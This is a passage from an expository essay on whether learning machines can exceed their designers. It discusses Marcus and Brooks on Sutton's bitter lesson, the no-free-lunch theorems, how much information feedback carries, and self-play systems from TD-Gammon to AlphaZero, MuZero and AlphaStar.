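Marcus also compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the screen pixels, the score and the available joystick moves. The Atari program had no built-in rules or game-specific representations, and it didn't use symmetries or tree search. Marcus assumes that it could not have mastered Go unaltered, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the structure the Atari program lacked. He suspects that DeepMind tried the experiment and didn't report the failure, but he offers no evidence for that. Silver and colleagues' measurements support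 his conclusion better, since their strongest network played far worse without search.

Marcus also objects that the built-in structure is narrow. A person who knows Go can play on a bigger board or try to lose on purpose, while AlphaGo Zero might need to train again from scratch. Success at Go, chess and shogi therefore shows that the machinery works for two-player games with no hidden information, but it is much weaker evidence that the machinery would work on other problems. Marcus would build in more general structure, such as representations of objects, places and causes. At a debate in 2017, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun said that none of the ten items on Marcus's list needed to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's early work on convolution started from the premise that good generalisation requires some prior knowledge of the task.

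Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He is less sure how widely it would help to add knowledge, because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds that help.

Some critics answer that evolution is itself a form of learning, so innate knowledge comes from experience. Marcus thinks this stretches the word "learning" so far that rock formations would count as learners. He says evolution is a way of building prior knowledge into a creature. His reply is reasonable, but it limits what his argument can prove about designers. If evolution gave children their innate machinery, such machinery can exist without anyone having understood it first, so a learner's need for some starting structure doesn't show that a person must supply it.

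### Brooks and the work that moves elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, which designers only apply in a different place. One of his examples is colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. Engineers could teach the network about colour with a much larger training set, but Brooks says that choosing and labelling the images would build in human knowledge just as surely as programming a stage to process colour. He calls this "sleight of hand", and says the same of designing the network and its training.

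He also wants to count the full cost of a solution, including money and electricity. Computers in self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. This is a good reason to build in knowledge when computation is expensive, but it doesn't directly affect how far a learner could go if someone paid for the computation.

"Sleight of hand" suggests that moving human work leaves the amount unchanged, but Brooks doesn't show that. DeepMind used much the same learning method for Go, chess and shogi, although people still had to supply each game's rules and board. Deep Blue's hand-written chess knowledge would have been useless in Go. A comparison of the three learning programs shows that it also matters where the knowledge goes.

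| Built in before learning | Samuel's checkers program | Atari program | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Yes | No | Yes |
| Looking ahead through moves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Convolution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Features that might make a position good | Yes | No | No |

Samuel's list of features contained his opinions about checkers, and any gap in it could weaken the program's play. AlphaGo Zero's designers did not supply such a list. Convolution makes it easier for the network to recognise a pattern anywhere on the board, but the network must still learn whether the pattern is useful. A reader commenting on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do this. Ashby's designer failed to do this when he banned queen sacrifices, which are sometimes the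 correct move.

### Knowing how to learn and knowing the answer

Marcus and Brooks make a strong case that learning systems are not completely independent of human knowledge. They do not show that a machine can't outperform its designers or find something new, and Samuel's program is a small example of a machine that did outperform its designer. Their argument would rule out either possibility only if giving a machine a way to learn also meant giving it what it goes on to learn.

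In one sense, human knowledge does stay inside the system. If a program plays only itself, and its designer fixes the rules and the sequence of random numbers, then everything it does follows from what the designer typed in. But the designer may not know what follows, just as Euclid did not know every theorem that follows from his axioms. Samuel had to run his program to find out its final weights, even though the program determined them. When a machine learns from the outside world, its behaviour no longer follows solely from what the designer typed in, because it also depends on information the designer never had. According to a passage reprinted in Creative Computing (1977), a computer can think or create only because a program gives it that capacity, but this does not mean it can be no more intelligent than its programmer.

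A machine can surprise its designer without having discovered anything. The designer of a calculator can't predict what it will display for a long division, but does know a method that always gives the right answer. Samuel had no such method for finding good checkers moves. He knew how to compare scores and adjust weights, but had to wait to see whether doing so would produce good play.

The distinction between knowledge of a problem and knowledge of its solution is not sharp. Samuel's rule that pieces are worth having is already part of the solution, while AlphaGo Zero's use of symmetry relies on a fact about Go that holds whatever the best strategy is. The more a designer specifies about what good solutions look like, the less the machine has left to find and the more damage a mistaken belief can do.

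Defenders of the bitter lesson can therefore accept most of what Marcus and Brooks say. Sutton's recommendation to use general methods that exploit computation is itself a human insight, and he considers it the kind worth building in because its value grows as computers improve. In 1959, Samuel weighed generality against efficiency when he compared a general-purpose network that learns from reward and punishment with a highly organised one designed to learn only certain things. He chose the organised kind because it was far more efficient on the machines he had, though it needed reprogramming for every new task.

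The weak point in this reply is its claim that tree search is general. Tree search helps in many board games, but Marcus notes that it added little in the Atari games, where short-term tactics were largely enough. He also argues that building in less is not better in itself. A robot could learn to walk by falling over, but its owner may prefer one that can already walk. How much to build in therefore depends on the task and on how serious mistakes during learning would be.

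### The same argument about language models

Language models are a harder case for defenders of the bitter lesson, because human writing supplies many answers as well as a way to learn. Rogers (2026) calls this the lesson's "human knowledge loophole". Her slides include the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Rogers also quotes Sutton's remark that these models are a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

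Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, largely agrees. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025), he says that people shape language models by choosing their data, fine-tuning them and designing their rewards. But he doesn't think animals prove that pure trial and error would work instead, because evolution has already trained their brains before birth. He leaves open whether anyone can build a system that learns only from interacting with the world.

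In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) says that leading companies are quietly moving towards systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic methods, the sort of hybrid he had seen in AlphaGo Zero. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he adds that developers need to learn from how people reason and represent concepts. He and Sutton agree that today's language models depend heavily on human knowledge. Sutton wants future systems to depend on it less, while Marcus wants designers to choose more carefully what they build in.

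## The case that the starting point and the feedback set the limit

Sutton and Marcus disagree about how much designers should build in. If the third position is right, the answer depends on the problem, because a learner can surpass its designers only where its *variation* reaches better solutions and its feedback distinguishes them from worse ones. Variation means whatever produces new attempts, such as drawing a bead in MENACE or the random changes in an evolutionary algorithm.

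This claim becomes more useful when people measure the two conditions, because the differences are enormous. Without numbers, it can sound like a truism, since a search can't find what it never tries. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning with a checker, lists recent studies of both conditions. Some examine *coverage*, roughly the chance that the starting system produces a correct answer at all, and others examine the limits of learning from results alone.

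### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that if a designer knows nothing about a problem, and every possible problem is equally likely, no search method can be expected to do better than any other.

In their setting, a problem is a function *f* that gives each candidate solution a score, and the numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite. A search algorithm tests one candidate after another, never the same one twice, and can use all the scores so far to choose the next. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem like this, for any two algorithms *a* and *b*:

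Σ<sub>*f*</sub> δ(*k*, *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> δ(*k*, *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *b*)))

*Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*) is the list of scores that algorithm *a* gets from its first *m* tests on problem *f*. The function *c* turns that list into a single measure of performance, such as the best score found. The symbol δ is 1 if this measure equals *k* and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation therefore counts the problems on which an algorithm performs at level *k*, and the two counts are equal for every *k*.

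A design with two yes/no choices shows why. It has four candidates, and if each one either passes or fails, there are 16 possible problems. Suppose an algorithm tests yes–yes and it passes. Eight of the 16 problems fit that result. Yes–no passes in four of them and fails in the other four, and the remaining two candidates split the same way. The first result therefore doesn't help the algorithm choose what to test next, and neither do later results. Averaged over all possible problems, an algorithm that always moves towards worse scores does as well as one that always moves towards better scores.

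The usual reply is that real problems are not spread evenly over all functions. Almost every way of scoring a large set of candidates is a patternless list of numbers, and people rarely face problems like that. Igel and Toussaint show that the theorem still holds for a narrower class of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the class. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 possible classes in the two-choice example meet this condition. That count is weak evidence about real problems, because nobody picks classes of problems at random. Their better argument is that in many practical problems, a small change to a candidate can't swing the score from the worst value to the best. Shuffling the scores breaks that regularity, so the condition fails.

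Ashby had made a similar point in his 1956 essay, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He thought continuity was common in nature and made search much quicker. In aircraft design, for example, strength and lightness mostly change gradually as the design changes. He considered chess an unrepresentative test for a mechanical brain, because moving a rook one square can transform the value of a position.

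Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that real problems may be unevenly spread but denies that this alone justifies any particular algorithm. In simplified notation, the chance that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance is

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*f*) · *D*(*f*)

where *P*(*f*) is the probability of facing problem *f* and *D*(*f*) is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on it. The sum is large only if the algorithm does well on the problems that are likely to come up, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with them. An uneven *P*(*f*) could just as well favour the algorithm that moves towards worse scores.

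Even the rule of keeping what has worked depends on such an alignment. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One picks the method that did best on data held back for testing, and the other picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist choosing the second way, and takes this as evidence that everyone already makes an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

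The theorem gives Marcus some support, since it implies that a learner needs a bias that fits its problems. But it doesn't require that a person understand why the bias fits. Wolpert and Macready say that structure in a problem must be known before it can *justify* the choice of an algorithm. An algorithm that suits its problems by luck works just as well as one chosen for a known reason.

The evidence on how specialised the bias has to be supports Sutton more. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data share a great deal of structure across fields. They measure this structure using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all random data sets are incompressible, while real ones usually have short descriptions, and neural networks seem to favour short descriptions too.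 In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged them as images, and gave them to convolutional networks designed for vision. The networks still favoured correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even language models with random weights favoured simple sequences.

Wolpert replied to an earlier argument of this kind that it assumes simple problems are more likely, which is consistent with the theorem. That seems right, but one assumption could then serve for many tasks, which is most of what a defender of general methods wants. A more serious limitation is that Goldblum and colleagues studied learning from data sets people had already collected, so their results don't show that the same preference for simplicity will find an unknown proof or a new strategy.

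Self-play is a partial exception to the theorem. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready consider a program that trains on sample games and then meets an opponent who may find the worst possible reply. Suppose the program has tried every reply to strategy A and the worst result is a draw. If it finds one reply that defeats strategy B, it can skip the remaining replies to B, because B's worst result is already worse than A's. Algorithms that take this shortcut do better than ones that don't, even averaged over all possible games. The shortcut reduces the number of tests but doesn't show which untried strategies are good.

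### A hundred yes/no choices

A lock with 100 switches shows how much feedback matters. Each switch can be up or down, and only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> settings opens the lock.

Suppose first that the lock either opens or stays shut. Moving the one success to a different setting gives another lock of the same kind, so Igel and Toussaint's condition holds and no strategy is better than any other. They also give the average number of tests needed to find a solution, which is (|*X*| + 1)/(*n* + 1) for |*X*| candidates of which *n* are solutions. For this lock, that is about 2<sup>99</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, which would take 20 trillion years at a billion tests a second. The difficulty also depends on how rare solutions are. If one setting in every million opened the lock, a search would need only about a million tests on average, however many switches there were. This agrees with Turing's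 view that random search works when satisfactory solutions are plentiful.

Now suppose a dial shows how many switches are in the correct position. A searcher can test any setting, then flip the switches one at a time, keeping each flip that raises the reading and undoing each one that lowers it. This takes at most 101 tests, one for the first setting and one for each switch.

Whoever built the lock's dial must have known the combination, but some real scores can be improved piece by piece without anyone knowing the answer. For example, a manufacturer can compare versions of a machine by adding up the prices of their parts. If the parts don't affect one another, choosing the cheapest option for each part gives the cheapest design.

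A good starting point can also make the search feasible, even without a dial. If the designer already knows the correct positions of 80 switches, only 20 remain, and the average falls to about 524,000 tests, or six days at one a second. But if the designer fixes even one of the 80 in the wrong position, no amount of searching will open the lock. Ashby's designer made this kind of mistake when he excluded queen sacrifices.

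Building in knowledge as a tendency is safer. Suppose the search generates settings at random, but each of the 100 switches has a 90 per cent chance of landing in its correct position. A complete setting is then correct about once in 38,000 attempts, since 0.9<sup>100</sup> is roughly 0.000027, and every other setting remains possible. A mistaken tendency still slows the search, because each switch with only a 10 per cent chance of being correct makes success nine times rarer. Ten such switches put success out of practical reach again.

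The kinds of changes a search tries can also limit it. Suppose no single flip would improve the current setting of 100 switches, but flipping one particular pair would. A search that changes one switch at a time and keeps only improvements is stuck. A search that tries pairs has 4,950 to test, which is manageable. If the improvement requires flipping ten particular switches together, there are more than 17 trillion combinations to try.

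A dial can also lead the search in the wrong direction. Suppose it counts the switches that are down, but gives its highest reading when all 100 are up, the setting that opens the lock. Flipping one switch at a time and keeping improvements almost always ends with every switch down, as far from the solution as possible, where any single flip lowers the reading. The dial provides plenty of information, but using it would take a different search method.

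The honest dial also shows that a tiny chance of success at the start doesn't have to set the limit. The first setting had one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of being right, yet the search needed at most 101 tests, because it only had to find one improvement at a time and the reading showed when it had found one.

### How much one trial can teach

Information theory gives a way to measure feedback. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a pass/fail result carries on average at most

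*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on training with pass/fail rewards, derives the maximum, which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. A learner that nearly always succeeds gets as little from each result as one that nearly always fails, because in both cases the result is no surprise.

| Chance of success | Bits per trial, at most | Trials per bit, at least |
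|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

These figures are averages, and the information arrives unevenly. When the chance of success is one in a thousand, a success provides about 10 bits and a failure only 0.0014. In an exchange reproduced in *sft v rl* (2025), the researcher Rishabh Agarwal points out that confirming a very rare solution should change a learner more than confirming a common one. That is true of the success itself, but the learner must usually produce hundreds of failures first, each providing almost no information.

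By the same measure, the two locks differ in how much information each test provides. Identifying one setting out of 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits. Without a dial, the first test provides less than 10<sup>−28</sup> bits. With the dial, each flip of a switch provides about one bit. Ashby noted in 1956 that a search using yes/no answers needs at least log₂ *N* answers to identify one of *N* possibilities. That minimum is 100 here, and the switch-by-switch method comes close to it. But a dial reading from 0 to 100 can provide up to 6.7 bits, so a better procedure could use fewer tests.

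In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula to explain why self-play has worked so well. A program that plays an equally strong opponent wins about half its games, so each result provides close to the maximum amount of information, and this remains true as both players improve.

Patel also compares being told the right answer with being told only whether an answer was right. Suppose an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words has to complete "The sky is". Seeing the word "blue" gives it about 16.6 bits of information. If it instead guesses a word at random and is told only whether the guess was right, it gets about 0.0002 bits on average. This is a strong reason to begin with human examples when they exist, even for a learner that will eventually surpass the people who wrote them.

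The gap grows as attempts get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model learning to predict text gets at most 16 bits of information per token (a word or piece of a word) early in training and about 3 by the end. If the model instead has to write 10,000 tokens before finding out whether it passed, it gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, and at most a hundredth of that if the task takes a million tokens.

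Ord says these figures are upper limits on what a learner could absorb, and that partial credit would raise them. Susan Zhang, another researcher in the exchange about rare successes, argues more strongly that the low figure comes from using a single pass/fail reward at the end and is not fundamental to reinforcement learning. Ord also notes that some information is worth more than the rest, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters and the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely does.

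*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning often improves language models within a few hundred steps even though rewards provide so little information. It proposes that all of this information concerns the task, and that the starting model can almost do the task already. A learner starting from nothing would need far more information than the rewards supply.

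"Close" can be roughly quantified. If a system already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, picking out a successful attempt takes about 10 bits of information. For the lock without a dial, it takes 100 bits. Researchers can therefore test the third position by measuring a model's success rate before training and checking whether it predicts what the model can learn.

### Where the new information comes from

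Bigelow's objection that a random source contains no information about chess has a precise answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the checker *V* as unknown and supposes that a system produces *N* candidates without any feedback from it. If everything that went into making the candidates was independent of the checker, they carry zero information about it, as Bigelow said. But if someone then uses the checker to select one candidate, *C*<sub>*K*</sub>, that choice can carry information, up to the limit

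*I*(*V*; *C*<sub>*K*</sub>) ≤ log₂ *N*

where *I* is the information that the selected candidate carries about the checker. Choosing the best of eight candidates adds at most 3 bits, and choosing the best of a million adds at most 20.

One round of selection is therefore a poor way to find a solution that takes 100 bits to specify. Repeated selection is much more powerful, because 100 successive choices between two alternatives can supply up to 100 bits, as they do on the lock with the dial. Even a single bit can make a large difference to performance, for example when half of all candidates work perfectly and the other half fail completely.

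Random variation still helps get around the designer's misjudgements, as Ashby intended. But it isn't essential, because the switch-by-switch method tests the switches in a fixed order and does just as well.

Ashby also rejected the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He compared the critic to a medieval engineer who insists that no machine can do more work than its operator puts in. A stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running, because the small effort of moving the coal releases the much larger energy stored in it. Similarly, a gardener chooses a sieve once, and it then sorts thousands of stones from the soil. A designer who chooses a test likewise leaves most of the selecting to the test. The introduction to the reprint goes further and counts the environment as part of the machine's true designer, because it supplies information that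 the explicit designer didn't have.

This works well for a machine that experiments on the outside world. A chess program that trains by self-play has no outside source of information, because the rules already imply the best moves, much as Euclid's axioms imply his theorems. Self-play gives it this information in a form it can use. *Verification with Transfer* draws the same distinction between the information a learner receives and the information it can use.

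### Checking an answer and finding one

A designer can therefore supply a test without supplying the answer. Anyone can check that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the difference becomes enormous. Similarly, a beginner can verify checkmate without knowing how to force it against a strong opponent.

This asymmetry is the main reason to expect that a machine can exceed its designers in some fields. Their knowledge still limits which tests they can write. They also need to give the machine a way to reach a solution that passes, or at least a series of improvements leading to one, because the machine can't learn from even a perfect test if every attempt fails.

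Even in games such as chess, confirming that a move is the best one available generally takes about as much work as finding it, because the checker has to consider the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. Checkmate shows who won but not whether the winner played well. In their analysis of self-play, Wolpert and Macready note that a program can't in general guarantee anything better than the worst possible result without testing every reply to at least one strategy. A program that trains against itself can therefore become much stronger and still have a weakness that none of its training opponents exploited.

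Other tests are incomplete because they sample only part of the goal. A program can pass every test its author wrote and still fail on an unusual input. A search that generates millions of programs is quite likely to find such a program, so gaps in the test matter more as the search makes more attempts.

Tests can also be too slow. A pass/fail verdict on a month-long project provides at most one bit of information a month. Ashby proposed searching in a model instead of the real thing. He thought a telescope search for Neptune might have taken a lifetime, whereas Le Verrier and Adams found it in a few months with pencil and paper. But their calculations worked because Newton's laws were accurate enough. If the model is wrong, the search finds what works in the model, which may not work in reality.

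Finally, for some tasks, judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who train a language model by choosing the better of two answers but pay little attention. Their choices may split evenly between the answers, and so appear to provide a full bit per comparison by the formula for *H*(*p*), yet provide almost no information about quality. If both answers are equally likely to be better, a rater who picks correctly 60 per cent of the time provides only about 0.03 bits per comparison, so one bit takes at least 35 comparisons. More comparisons can average out careless mistakes, but not a mistake that all the raters share.

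## How much human input game players can do without

Games are a good test of how much a learning machine needs from people, because the rules decide who has won and a program can play as many games as its computing power allows. Since the early 1990s, researchers have removed human contributions one by one: expert games, hand-made features, adjustments for a particular game, the game rules used to look ahead, and finally the learning rule. Most of these changes required a great deal of computation but reduced playing strength only slightly. The main exception is the video game StarCraft II, where a program trained without human games rated below the easiest built-in opponent.

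### Backgammon without expert games

In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote Neurogammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from recorded expert games. Its input was the number of checkers on each point of the board, plus a few hand-made features that encoded expert concepts. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the results of training a network by having it play against itself, without the expert games.

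TD-Gammon's network takes in a position and estimates the result. After each dice roll, the program scores every legal move and plays the best one, for both sides. It then uses later estimates to correct earlier ones, much like the numbers on the matchbox lids in the noughts-and-crosses example:

*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = *α* (*Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>*t*</sub>) Σ<sub>*k*≤*t*</sub> *λ*<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*Y*<sub>*k*</sub>

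Here *w* is the network's weights, *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is its estimate at step *t*, and *α* is a small number that sets the learning speed. The gradient ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*Y*<sub>*k*</sub> gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at step *k*. If the estimate rises from one step to the next, the formula raises the estimates for the positions that led there. The factor *λ* weakens this correction for earlier positions. With *λ* at 0.7, a position three steps further back gets about a third of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

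At first the network's weights were random, and games lasted hundreds or thousands of steps instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed checkers and avoid exposing its own. After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, so self-play had made up for the lack of expert games and hand-designed features. In an earlier paper, Tesauro reports that such networks surpassed comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert data. Their internal units had also developed patterns that resembled useful features, and Samuel had wanted his checkers program to develop features on its own in this way.

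The network still played worse without the hand-made features. With only the raw board as input, it reached a strong intermediate level. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features back in to make TD-Gammon 1.0, which lost only 13 points in 51 games against some of the best players in the world. Version 2.1, which had trained for longer and also looked ahead, lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

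Backgammon itself also helped. Dice push a program into positions it would not have chosen and ensure that even random play eventually ends. Because of the dice, a small change in a position also usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, so the program can improve gradually. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair removed Tesauro's learning rule. They started with a network of about 4,000 weights, all zero, and used simple hill-climbing, in which slightly altered copies challenge the current champion. This produced a competitive player, which suggests that much of TD-Gammon's success came from the game and from self-play. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver note the "lingering disappointment" that several attempts to repeat that success in chess, Go and Othello had failed.

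### One method for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but its designers had fitted parts of the program to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed most of those parts to make AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero doesn't use the symmetries of the Go board, and its search settings are the same for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except that the amount of random noise depends on the typical number of legal moves in each game. It is still given the rules, and it still uses tree search and a convolutional network. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of network suits chess less well than Go, since a queen can cross the board in one move.

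AlphaZero played chess against Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions using features made by human grandmasters. In 100 games at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine. AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different kinds of hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the margin came from learning.

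In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so removing the Go-specific parts at least did not weaken the program. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but this took a lot of computation, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating its games and 64 more training the network.

### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out what position will follow each possible move. In many real problems nobody can write such rules down. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe, learns a substitute for them. It has three parts:

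*s*<sup>0</sup> = *h*(observations so far)

*r*<sup>*k*</sup>, *s*<sup>*k*</sup> = *g*(*s*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, *a*<sup>*k*</sup>)

**p**<sup>*k*</sup>, *v*<sup>*k*</sup> = *f*(*s*<sup>*k*</sup>)

The function *h* turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers, *s*<sup>0</sup>. The function *g* takes an imagined move, *a*<sup>*k*</sup>, and produces a new list and a predicted reward, *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. The function *f* predicts from each list how probable each next move is and how well the game will go. The tree search works as before, except that it moves between these lists and never uses the actual rules.

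To train the three parts, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played and feeds five of its moves through *g*, one at a time. It adjusts the weights so that its predictions come closer to the rewards it received, the results that followed and the moves the search preferred. The lists need to keep only what helps with those three predictions, which is much less than a full description of a screen or board and doesn't have to include where the pieces are.

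MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. It trained with searches of about a tenth of a second per move, but when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it ten seconds per move in Go, searching with its learned model still worked as well as searching with the real rules.

The same program also learned 57 Atari video games, where earlier programs that planned with a learned model had done poorly. On a scale where a human tester scores 100 per cent, its median score was 2,041 per cent, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best previous program. Looking ahead helped less in these games than in Go, and searching more than about 100 imagined continuations brought no further gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari.

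MuZero needed about 20 billion frames of experience, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A second version, which re-analysed its old games to learn more from them, reached a median of 731 per cent with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

People still supplied the rules in one sense, because someone had to program the games that MuZero played. Removing the rules from MuZero's planning still matters because it separates two things they had given AlphaZero, an environment that responded to its moves and rewarded it, and a description of how that environment worked. MuZero needed only the environment. For a robot, the physical world could be that environment, though it can't run thousands of times faster than real time.

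### Learning how to learn

In all these programs, people had chosen the learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in the weights. A Google DeepMind team that included David Silver (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced this formula with a second neural network, called a *meta-network*. It starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule.

A large population of agents, all using the same meta-network, then plays many different games. The meta-network reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. After some of these updates, the system estimates how well the agents are doing and calculates what change to the meta-network would have raised their rewards. It makes that change and repeats the process. The agents also output extra predictions with no assigned meaning, so the meta-network can learn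 how to use them. Some came to anticipate large rewards, and others came to anticipate how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

Oh and colleagues developed a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and then used it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They developed a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones on several demanding benchmarks. The rules also improved as the team added more, and more varied, games.

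Later tests show that the advantage depends on the conditions. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares the discovered rule with A2C and PPO, two standard human-designed rules, on the Atari game Breakout when the controls are reversed during training. The discovered rule's average score fell from 9.8 before the reversal to 8.8 at the end, while A2C and PPO finished at 5.2 and 5.3.

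*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports a less favourable result on the same game. It compared Disco103 with DQN, an older human-designed method, using small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen. DQN scored 9.2 on Breakout and Disco103 scored 1.6. DQN also did better on three of the other five games, while Disco103 did better on Qbert and Seaquest. Disco103 was developed for very different agents, so the result is better evidence of how well the rule transfers than of how well it performs at its best.

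People had still designed the games from which the rule was learned. In his main experiment, Gaspard tried to remove this human input too, by generating games in which a random neural network determines what each action does and another helps determine the reward. After learning from sixteen of these games, his rule did better than its untrained version in all 26 games he tested, including six that people had designed, but it did worse than DQN in all six. This was a single run by an independent researcher, with less than a hundredth of the experience that went into Disco57, so it can't show how well the approach could work.

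Discovering the learning rule, Disco103, also took a lot of computation, which Gaspard puts at 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's processor cores. The people who designed the process chose to judge learning rules by the reward their agents earn. The system therefore still contains human insight, but that insight is much less directly tied to the moves of any particular game.

### StarCraft II, where the human games mattered

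StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, reached the game's top league, Grandmaster, and was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. It began by imitating people, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. They trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, and imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of players.

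The agents then trained by reinforcement learning, but the human games still influenced them in two ways. Training penalized the agents when their choices drifted from those of the imitating network, and it sometimes gave them extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

Vinyals and colleagues tested what each use of human games contributed, in a simplified setting with one map and limited training. They measured results on an Elo scale where a program that never acts rates 0 and the easiest opponent built into the game rates 418.

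| How the agent used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| As a starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent without human games was hardly better than doing nothing. More surprisingly, the middle of the table shows that reinforcement learning added only 84 points when human play was just its starting point. Adding the penalty that kept the agent near human play gained another 380. The human games therefore seem to have been most useful as a continuing guide to what was worth trying.

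Part of the reason is the size of the game. AlphaStar chooses from about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step, compared with at most 361 points in Go, and takes thousands of actions before the game is won or lost. If a plan needed 20 decisions in the right order, and a random player had a one-in-ten chance of making each correctly, the player would complete the plan about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) puts the chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost zero, even with strong self-play.

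The other difficulty is that the early steps of a good strategy can make the agent worse. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft before it knows how to use them, it will lose more often, and reinforcement learning will make it less likely to build them. The agent would have to learn several things together before any of them helped it win. AlphaStar also couldn't look ahead using the game's exact rules, as AlphaGo Zero did, to work out the consequences of an unusual move.

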